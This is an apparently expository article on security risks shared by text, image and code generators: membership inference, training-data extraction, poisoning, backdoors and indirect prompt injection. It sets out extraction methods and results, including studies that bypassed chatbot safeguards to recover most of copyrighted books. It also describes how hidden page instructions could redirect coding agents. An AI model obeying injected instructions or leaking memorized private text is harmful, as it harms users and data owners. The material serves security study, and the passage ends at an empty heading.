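# Security risks that text and image generators share with code models: data extraction, poisoning and output manipulation

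## How text, image and code generators are built, and who could attack them

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of examples and then produce new material of the same kind, such as text, pictures or computer code. Chatbots, image generators and programming assistants all run on them. A generative model learns its behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules, so it is exposed to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker may recover passages or pictures from the training data by querying the model in the right way (extraction), change how the finished model behaves by getting material into that data (poisoning), or steer what the model produces by controlling its input during use (output manipulation).

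*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the risks of models that write code into three: the models write insecure code, attackers can tamper with or manipulate the models themselves, and there are downstream effects, such as flawed output entering the training data of later models. The brief treats the second risk as one that code models share with other generative AI systems, which "have known vulnerabilities to several types of adversarial attacks," and describes what some of those attacks might look like when the output is code. Ji, Jun and colleagues tested only the first risk themselves. For the second they relied on other people's research, so the brief assumes a common weakness more than it demonstrates one, and it leaves open whether text, images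 and code are equally exposed.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sequence $x$ of $N$ tokens is the product of these separate predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

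If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to reduce $-\log p(x)$, which makes that text more probable. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the phrase's probability rises to about 0.85, and a model that receives the first token will usually supply the other two. A model learns grammar and common facts from most text this way, but when the text is one particular person's phone number, the model has memorized the number.

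The model generates text by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model that produces its output one piece at a time in this way is called autoregressive.

A code model is a language model with code in its training data. It processes brackets and indentation as tokens, just as it does words. Some code models are specialists, such as the first version of Codex, which OpenAI made in 2021 by further training a version of its general model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Others are general-purpose models that also write code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists software code alongside ordinary prose in a text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. Such a model uses the same weights for text and code, so both uses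 share any flaw in them. The two uses can still differ in how easily an attacker can reach the relevant training data and in what the model has permission to do. Image generators are harder to compare with code models because many of them work on a different principle.

### Removing noise

Diffusion models were the backbone of commercial image generators when Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, compared them with newer rivals. Their training begins with damage. The training program takes a photograph $x$, picks a noise level $s$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

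$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_s$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. At 0.99 the photograph keeps a weight of 0.995 and the noise gets 0.1, which looks like slight grain. At 0.01 the weights swap, and the photograph has all but vanished. The model receives the noisy image, the noise level and a numerical encoding $z$ of the caption, and it outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ of the noise. Training reduces the average squared distance between the estimate and the noise that actually went in:

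$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_s \mid s, z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the model estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for dozens of steps, until a picture is left. At every step, the model receives the user's text prompt in place of the caption used in training. Many generators estimate the noise twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerate the difference so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. A few text generators work in a similar way, filling in masked words over several rounds.

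### Pictures as tokens

Autoregressive image models apply the next-token formula to pictures. In the original version, $t_n$ was the $n$th pixel, and the model predicted pixels row by row, left to right. This takes a lot of computation, since a 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels. Current models compress the image first. An encoder turns it into a small grid of numerical vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a learned codebook. The image becomes a short sequence of these entries, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. With one token for every 16-by-16 pixel patch, the same image takes 256 tokens, and a model can learn to predict them much as a language model predicts words.

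Of the three image generators that Kowalczuk and colleagues examined, VAR predicts whole grids of tokens, from coarse to fine, and RAR trains on tokens in shuffled order. MAR produces its tokens with a small diffusion model that takes 100 noise-removal steps, so autoregressive and diffusion models overlap.

The way a model generates output determines what an attacker can use. An autoregressive model continues from a fragment, such as the opening lines of a file or the first tokens of a photograph, and assigns a probability to every token. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that someone trying to extract a training image from a diffusion model can vary only the prompt or class label. The internal value that can help identify a training image is the diffusion model's error in estimating noise.

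### One web page, from crawler to chatbot

A photographer's online tutorial on resizing pictures in bulk might contain a few paragraphs of text, twenty lines of Python, a captioned portrait of a friend and the photographer's email address. A text generator, an image generator and a code model could all learn from it.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page. The crawler may belong to Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages, or to an AI company. Anthropic drew on Common Crawl for Claude Opus 5 and also ran its own crawler from March 2024 to July 2026. This step gives an outsider a first chance to influence the future model, because anyone who can edit a public page can change what the crawler saves.

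Developers then clean the data. In the pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a language model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, fixed rules remove low-quality and repetitive text, another step discards near-copies, and a trained filter removes advertisements, navigation bars and boilerplate line by line. Another model checks for prohibited content. A well-written tutorial with a subtle flaw in its code could pass all these checks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that finding poisoned examples in a large collection may be very difficult.

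The portrait may end up separately in a dataset of images and captions. Some publishers of training datasets provide only a list of web addresses, and each developer has to download the content. Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content at that address.

The text and code then enter pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Most of the data comes from web pages. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the roughly 6 trillion tokens for *Olmo 3* (2025), and web data makes up about 80% of the 450-billion-token mix for *OPEN-1B* (2026), another language model with a published recipe. *OPEN-1B* joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so the tutorial may share a window with an unrelated page. The run covers 0.89 of a pass through each source and repeats no document, but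 it can include near-copies because the team did not remove the overlap between two of its web collections. If other sites have copied the tutorial, its text may therefore appear in training more than once, which could make the model more likely to memorize it.

Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Afterwards, the model retains only whatever trace the page left in its weights. If no filter masked the email address, that trace may include it, and an attacker could try to extract it from this point on.

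Post-training turns the result into a model that follows instructions. People write good answers and rank competing ones. The developer then trains the model on the written answers and rewards it for producing the kind of output people preferred. For code and mathematics, automatic checks can supply the reward. The photographer has no part in this stage, but other outsiders may. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the answers and rankings can come from many people, any of whom could be hostile. Anthropic also trains on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it or who send feedback.

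Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with standing instructions (the system prompt), filters and often a web search tool. When a user asks how to shrink a folder of pictures, the product can fetch the current version of the tutorial and add its text to the model's input beside the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The model can therefore treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. This gives the photographer, or anyone who has broken into the site, a second chance to put text into the system, and this time it takes effect without retraining.

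### Who can attack, and with what access

The people who could interfere along this route differ in where they stand.

| Attacker | What they control during training | What they control during use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Chats and ratings, if the developer trains on them | Prompts, uploaded files and pictures |
| Publisher of web content | Text, code and pictures that crawlers collect | Pages that the product fetches |
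| Supplier of a dataset | Examples, captions or preferred answers | Nothing directly |
| Supplier of a model | The weights | Any behavior planted in the weights |

Vassilev and colleagues group the same attackers by capability: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the system reads while running, and control of the model itself. One person can have several of these capabilities. Users are the only group in the table who routinely read the model's output, so extraction is mainly an attack by users. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, so a few thousand probing requests would hardly stand out by volume alone. An attempt by users to get past the developer's restrictions is called a jailbreak.

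A publisher who hides instructions in a page is attempting indirect prompt injection, and the victim is usually a user who asked an innocent question. Suppliers can act earlier by planting a backdoor, a behavior that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. To activate it, the supplier must either query the finished system or choose a trigger that ordinary users are likely to type. Model suppliers matter because many developers start from weights that another organization trained, and some planted backdoors have survived the developer's further training.

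Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the interface open to any customer. Gray-box attacks fall in between; an attacker might have the weights, for example, but not the training data. Researchers often use these terms more loosely. Even in their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box access" for open-weight models, which anyone can download, although many developers of these models keep the training data private. Black-box access also varies, since some services return token probabilities with the text and others return only the text.

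For a commercial product, a successful black-box attack is more alarming than a white-box one, because any paying customer has the access it requires. White-box studies test a system against the worst case. They can also be relevant to closed products, since attackers can develop some attacks on an open-weight model and then use them on a closed one. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also change the model, but this affects only their own copy unless they distribute it, which makes them a supplier.

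The harm any of these attackers can do depends on the model's permissions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks by the access they require, from typing into the model directly, through planting text in third-party content, to tampering with the tools that a model calls. It also considers how independently the victim system acts and how far the damage spreads. An instruction hidden in the photographer's tutorial might cause a chatbot to give its user a misleading summary. A coding agent, which is a code model that can also read files, run commands and use tools, might carry out the instruction on the user's computer. Ji and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2024, that broad permissions can make a code model more useful to an organization but also give an attacker a way into the organization's internal systems.

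## What counts as memorization, membership and extraction

Suppose a chatbot trained on the photographer's tutorial answers a question with the photographer's email address. The model may have memorized the address, guessed it from the photographer's name and website, or copied it from a page that the search tool had just fetched. Only the first case is extraction, even though the output is the same in all three.

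A text or picture is a member if it was in the model's training dataset. It is memorized if the model's weights encode that specific example, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. It is extracted when the model reproduces the memorized example in its output. Extracted examples are therefore always memorized, and memorized examples are always members, but most members are never memorized. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings and estimated that models of this type can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text of one recent model of that size took up about 7 terabytes.

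Anyone who has the training dataset can check membership by searching it, but others have to infer it from the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as deciding whether a given record was in the training data by querying the model. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone can reveal something sensitive. The simplest attack classifies a text as a member if the model gives it a high enough probability. But a high probability may only mean that the text is easy to predict, which is equally a problem for claims about memorization and extraction.

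### Comparing training text with new text

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately silly experiment to show that reproducing training text doesn't prove memorization. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from that data word for word. The model reproduced 70.1% of them exactly, but it also reproduced 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles that postdate its training. It was copying from the prompt, so the 70.1% rate doesn't measure memorization or extraction.

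Earlier researchers mostly dealt with this case by disallowing such prompts. Cooper and colleagues instead require a comparison. They collect control texts that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but were not in the training data. They give every text a score, usually the probability that the model produces it from a given prompt, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N + 1}$$

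where $N$ is the number of controls. With 99 controls, two of which score as high as the candidate, $p = 3/100 = 0.03$. That passes a 5% threshold, so the test supports a claim of memorization.

The formula works because a candidate from outside the training data, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to land at any rank among the 100 scores. Such a text would reach the top five 5% of the time, so a researcher who claims memorization only for the top five will do so wrongly for at most 5% of texts outside the training data. This is called a conformal test, and it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. With 99 controls, $p$ can never fall below 0.01, and a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999.

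The repeated passages fail this test without a special rule to exclude them. If the model copies about 70 of 99 controls, a copied candidate gets $p = 0.71$. Other general causes of high scores, such as repetitive text or a very insistent prompt, also raise the controls' scores.

In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. They reported finding such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues, using a somewhat looser criterion for success, found a 14-token prompt that drew this 17-token line from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 cannot have memorized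 Brunson's remark, so passing this test does not prove that it memorized Gretzky's line, although it may well have. The two cases also differ, since the prompt for Brunson's remark reused several of its words and the prompt for Gretzky's line did not, and a single recent remark does not show how often the test is wrong.

A candidate that fails the test may still be stored in the weights in a form that this prompt and score do not reveal. The error rate applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 new texts at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms.

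### Why length matters

Token probabilities multiply, so small differences per token quickly become large differences over a passage. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.99, a 10-token passage has a probability of about 0.9 and a 50-token passage about 0.6. At 0.5 per token, the figures are about 0.001 and $10^{-15}$. A model that is merely good at English will therefore sometimes produce the right 10 tokens, but almost never the right 50 unless the text is extremely repetitive.

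For this reason, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, according to A. Feder Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper was also lead author on the paper that introduced the test above, and the arguments in the two works are much the same.

The Wikipedia experiment in that paper shows how much the results depend on the length of the ending the model must reproduce. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each and had it always pick the most probable next token. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. Predictability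 alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions, though nobody can say which ones. With 50-token endings, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. Those false positives came from a single control, which turned out to contain text that was in the training data.

A low $p$ can be misleading. In these figures, a correct 10-token ending has $p = 0.0184$, which is below a 5% threshold. This doesn't make it 98% likely that the model memorized the ending, because correct completions are rare among training passages too.

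The greedy rule of always picking the top token gives only a yes-or-no result. Cooper and colleagues used the exact probability of each ending to set a finer threshold. To hold false positives to about 0.1%, they required a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token ending but only $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$ for a 50-token ending. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones, even though long endings are much harder to reproduce.

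The thresholds for whole books are much lower still. The same team paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with recent books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025). They scored every 50-token passage of the recent book, excluded quotations from older works such as Poe's "The Raven," and used the highest remaining score as the threshold. The thresholds lay between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. The highest is equivalent to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, so a passage that averages 0.5 exceeds it by nearly six orders of magnitude.

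By this standard, Llama had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%), but almost none of the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is the highest score in one control book, so it has no certified error rate, and a different control book might have given a higher threshold. Multiplying the thresholds by 100,000 lowers the three figures to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result would hold even if the thresholds were much too low.

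Memorized text of this kind can be impossible to sample in practice. If a passage has probability $q$, the chance of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^n$. For $q = 10^{-21}$, a 95% chance requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and the model is also nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. With 100,000 queries per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies drops from 68.5% to 12.3%.

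The second number matters more to an attacker, because computing a passage's probability requires a copy of the passage, which someone trying to steal it does not have. An attacker who can see token probabilities can also follow many likely continuations at once instead of sampling at random, which can turn up some passages that sampling would almost never produce.

### Near matches in text and pictures

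An exact match is a poor criterion for a leak, because a chatbot that reproduces a confidential letter with one comma missing has still leaked it. Researchers often measure the difference between the output and the original as an edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use an example from *The Great Gatsby* to show that a test for exact copies can miss near-verbatim ones. Given the opening of one passage, Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.1431 of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. Two close variants had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of a recognizable copy was at least 0.3579. Always picking the most probable token would have produced one of the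 variants, and a test that required an exact match would have recorded no extraction. Adding up the probabilities of all near matches is impractical, because more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from any given one by at most two token substitutions. The team instead searched for the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, allowing near matches raised the share of sequences that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

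Edit distance fits prose better than code. Renaming a variable that occurs six times in a function doesn't change what the function does, but it takes at least six substitutions, which exceeds the five-token tolerance these researchers often use.

Near matches affect membership too. If the training data contained a copy of the tutorial with slightly different punctuation, the tutorial was effectively in it too. Controls must therefore have no close copy in the dataset, which is hard to guarantee for text from the web. Mistakes of this kind make the test more conservative, because a control that the model has memorized raises the threshold.

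Pictures need a looser criterion still, because two files can look the same and differ in nearly every pixel. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, count a training image as extracted if some practical method, which does not receive that image as input, produces a picture within a set distance of it. They measure the distance between pictures $a$ and $b$ as

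$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding pixel values between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the number of values. If every value is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. For Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, they set the limit at 0.15. As a reference point, saving a picture again as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. One portrait that the model generated lay 0.031 from a photograph in its training data, and the two look nearly identical.

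When the same researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable picture of him. The four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so the picture did not count as extraction. The model had learned what Obama looks like from many photographs and produced a new one. Nasr and colleagues point out that such pictures can still raise privacy concerns, so their criterion does not cover every risk. The distance limit also missed another 13 near-copies, which they found by inspecting the most likely candidates by eye.

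A fixed limit can also be too generous. In a test with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, the researchers lowered the limit to 0.05, and nearly all the "extracted" images turned out to be plain blue skies or green landscapes, because such images all resemble one another. They switched to a relative measure, which compares the distance to the nearest training image with the average distance to the 50 nearest. A generated sky 0.06 from its nearest match no longer counted as extracted, because many other training images were about as close. Another picture did count at 0.07, because almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away.

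Much like the controls for text, this separates a match with one particular example from a match with a whole category. However, the comparison images come from the training data, so this doesn't give a false-positive rate. To measure that rate, researchers would need to repeat the search with similar images that the model was never trained on.

### Is extraction good evidence of memorization?

Researchers have criticized extraction studies from two directions: some for claiming too much memorization, others for treating extraction as proof of memorization at all.

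Cooper applies the first criticism to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a prominent recent paper in which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues further trained three leading models, including GPT-4o, to expand plot summaries into full prose. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not part of this further training. Cooper objects that the percentage counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages being tested, so a capable model could rebuild many short phrases from the names and events in the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the percentage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

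*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have been the obvious check. It did include a control in which the further training used invented stories instead of real books. GPT-4o still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the study described as near-zero extraction. Cooper reasonably replies that 19.4% is about a fifth of the book and can't be called near zero just because it came from a control. These problems don't affect the study's longest matches, which exceed 460 words. No summary could supply those by accident, so the models had memorized at least parts of some books, but the 85–90% figure remains unsupported.

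The opposite criticism starts from an experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and collected about 152,000 passages for which it could produce the next 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, it completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

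The researchers traced a random selection of the surviving passages back to the training data, and in every case they found near-copies that the filter had missed. They found no case in which the model had arrived at a passage by what they call "creative generalization." Cooper and colleagues argue that near-copies are members, so completing such a passage is ordinary memorization. The experiment supports that reading, even though the model appears to be reciting text it never trained on. It also shows that a developer who searches the training data only for exact phrases cannot establish that a text was absent.

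Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can exploit this gap. They further trained models on altered copies of a new text, for instance with every second token replaced at random, and even a model with half a billion weights then completed the original exactly. An attacker could use the same method to get a particular text into a model despite a filter that looks for matching phrases.

Morris and colleagues object on more general grounds. The right prompt can make a language model output almost any string, and a model that can do arithmetic will give the answer to a sum whether or not the sum was in its training data. They propose measuring memorization in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

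$$m(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.5 and the model under test gives each 0.99, the model under test has memorized about 49 bits of the passage. If both give 0.99, it has memorized nothing by this measure, because the passage was easy to predict. For ordinary text, the reference was a larger model trained on much more data, including all the data used to train the model under test. The reference model may also have memorized the passage, which would make the measure too low.

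The two camps agree more on the main question than their wording suggests. Both hold that reproducing a text is not enough to show memorization, and both measure how far the model exceeds a baseline. Morris and colleagues compare two models on the same text, while Cooper and colleagues compare different texts under the same model. The second method is easier to apply to a finished product, which may have no suitable reference model.

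Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To show a court that a developer used a particular book, an author would need to know how often a model trained without that book would score it just as highly. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out, and testing other books does not settle the question, since this one might be unusually predictable. Using control texts from after the training cutoff creates another problem. They mention new names and events, so a model may give them lower scores for reasons unrelated to membership, which makes a threshold based on them too low.

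Cooper and colleagues concede the second point and describe their matching as a best effort. On the first, their guarantee covers only a candidate chosen by the same rule as the controls, such as a random Wikipedia article, and not a book that someone picked because they already suspected it. The objection therefore matters most for passages just above the threshold. It matters little for long passages that a model reproduces, which Zhang and colleagues themselves accept as sound evidence.

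They also accept canaries, which are random strings that a publisher plants in its own material. For example, a news site might add a random nine-digit number to an article. Because the site picks the number at random from a billion possibilities, the probability that a model ranks it among its thousand most likely by chance is at most one in a million.

The same idea helps with short secrets. A phone number or password is much shorter than 50 tokens but can be far harder to predict than a long sentence. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, describes an attacker who tries possible values from most to least probable according to the model. The paper measures memorization by how early the attacker reaches the true value.

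### Security and copyright

Much of the argument about evidence comes from copyright lawsuits. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) observe in *The Files Are in the Computer* that the parties to these lawsuits do not even agree on what memorization is, and they argue that a model that has memorized a work may count as a copy of it. A German court took a similar view in a case against OpenAI.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) disagree in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They compare the model to an encrypted file that nobody can open, which contains all the information in a work but arguably isn't a copy. They argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A new story that borrows a novel's characters and plot may infringe without repeating a sentence. Because copyright does not protect facts, a model that recites bare facts from a news article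 may not infringe.

Security priorities are nearly the reverse of those in copyright cases. Revealing a bare fact, such as a home address, can do serious harm. An attacker also needs only one success, so security researchers look for a model's worst-case behavior, while its typical behavior may matter more in court.

Cost also matters differently for copyright and security. Under copyright law, it matters whether a copy could replace the original in the market. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o runs in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 per book. Those runs recovered only scattered fragments of each book, and a shop sells the whole book for much less. Someone trying to recover a company's password might be willing to pay $140.

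## Recovering training text and code from language models

Researchers distinguish between untargeted and targeted extraction of training data. In untargeted extraction, an attacker has a model generate a large amount of text and picks out the parts most likely to come from its training data. In targeted extraction, an attacker looking for something specific often already has part of a document, such as an email that breaks off just before a phone number, and can check whether the model supplies the rest.

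### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried untargeted extraction on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that Carlini's team had the model generate large amounts of text, some of it from snippets of web pages, and then ranked the results with membership inference scores. One score compared a text's probability with its compressed size. Because repetitive text compresses well, this comparison was meant to keep easily predicted lines from ranking high. The attack recovered sensitive information from the training data.

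Chatbots are harder to test because developers train them to answer users, not to continue their sentences. A chatbot may not complete a memorized passage when given the first half. In 2023 another team found prompts that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and produce training text unrelated to the prompt. The researchers compared the output with a large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

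Researchers usually test for targeted extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This test can miss a serious leak, as with the passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues found passages that a model had no chance of completing exactly under their sampling rule, but more than 85% of the time it completed them with only a few wrong tokens.

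Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the amount of context in the prompt. In later experiments, Al Sahili and colleagues gave several models the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages from their training data. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, completed 19.8% of the passages exactly, compared with 50.8% for a model with 1.3 billion weights and 70.6% for one with 6 billion.

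These rates are high because the passages came from a public competition whose organizers had chosen easy ones. According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023), the organizers kept only passages that the model with 1.3 billion weights could complete from 100 tokens of context. With 50 tokens, the same model failed on about half of them, even though Al Sahili and colleagues let it generate 20 candidates for each. The model had certainly stored those passages but could not reproduce them from the shorter context.

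To measure the effect of repetition, Al Sahili and colleagues further trained two small models on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, a standard dataset for privacy research. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a phone number with 14,500 ordinary ones, and repeated some of the 2,000 up to five times. They then gave each model the text that came before each number. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. Qwen 2.5 1.5B completed 44.8% and 94.4%. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models' earlier training may have included some of the numbers, but that would not explain why the rate rises with repetition.

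An attacker can also combine methods. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* reports that small changes to a prompt, a smaller version of the model or a copy saved earlier in training can each bring out different text. Combining them doubled the amount of text at risk, and the effect persisted when developers had removed duplicates from the training data. A study that tries one prompt on one model therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how much text an attacker could extract.

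### Whole books from commercial chatbots

The longest passage recovered from ChatGPT would fill about two pages. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a commercial chatbot would reproduce a whole book. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on eleven books still under copyright in the United States and two in the public domain. Llama 3.1 70B was known to have heavily memorized most of the thirteen.

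The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, usually the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the real text, they asked the model to go on, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without any bypassing of safeguards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed theirs.

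A chatbot that continues a novel often mixes copied sentences with invented ones, so the researchers needed a strict way to count. Their program finds runs of identical words in the book and the output, joins runs that are at most two words apart, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything under 100 words. The share of the book that survives is its near-verbatim recall:

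$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{identical words in the surviving passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Words in the gaps between matching runs don't count, nor do passages that appear in the wrong order. In one stretch of *Frankenstein*, several short runs merged into a 141-word passage, which counted. Gemini's version of a page from *The Da Vinci Code* had many shorter matches, but none counted.

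For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the most successful run on each model gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1's 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. When the researchers restarted at the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the low figure partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of memorization.

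This novel was an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had picked books it expected to be able to extract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced more than 94% of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

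As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and every model failed at the opening. Every model also failed at the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in a widely used training dataset, so this failure doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data. The length of the matches is better evidence that the models had memorized the other books.

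Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four models by these figures, because they adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. They told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and when they checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and different training or safeguards could have made extraction easier or harder.

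Extracting most of the Harry Potter novel from Gemini cost $2.44. But many websites quote and copy a book this famous, so its sentences may appear many times in the training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a private letter that appears there only once.

### Sorting real extractions from wrong guesses

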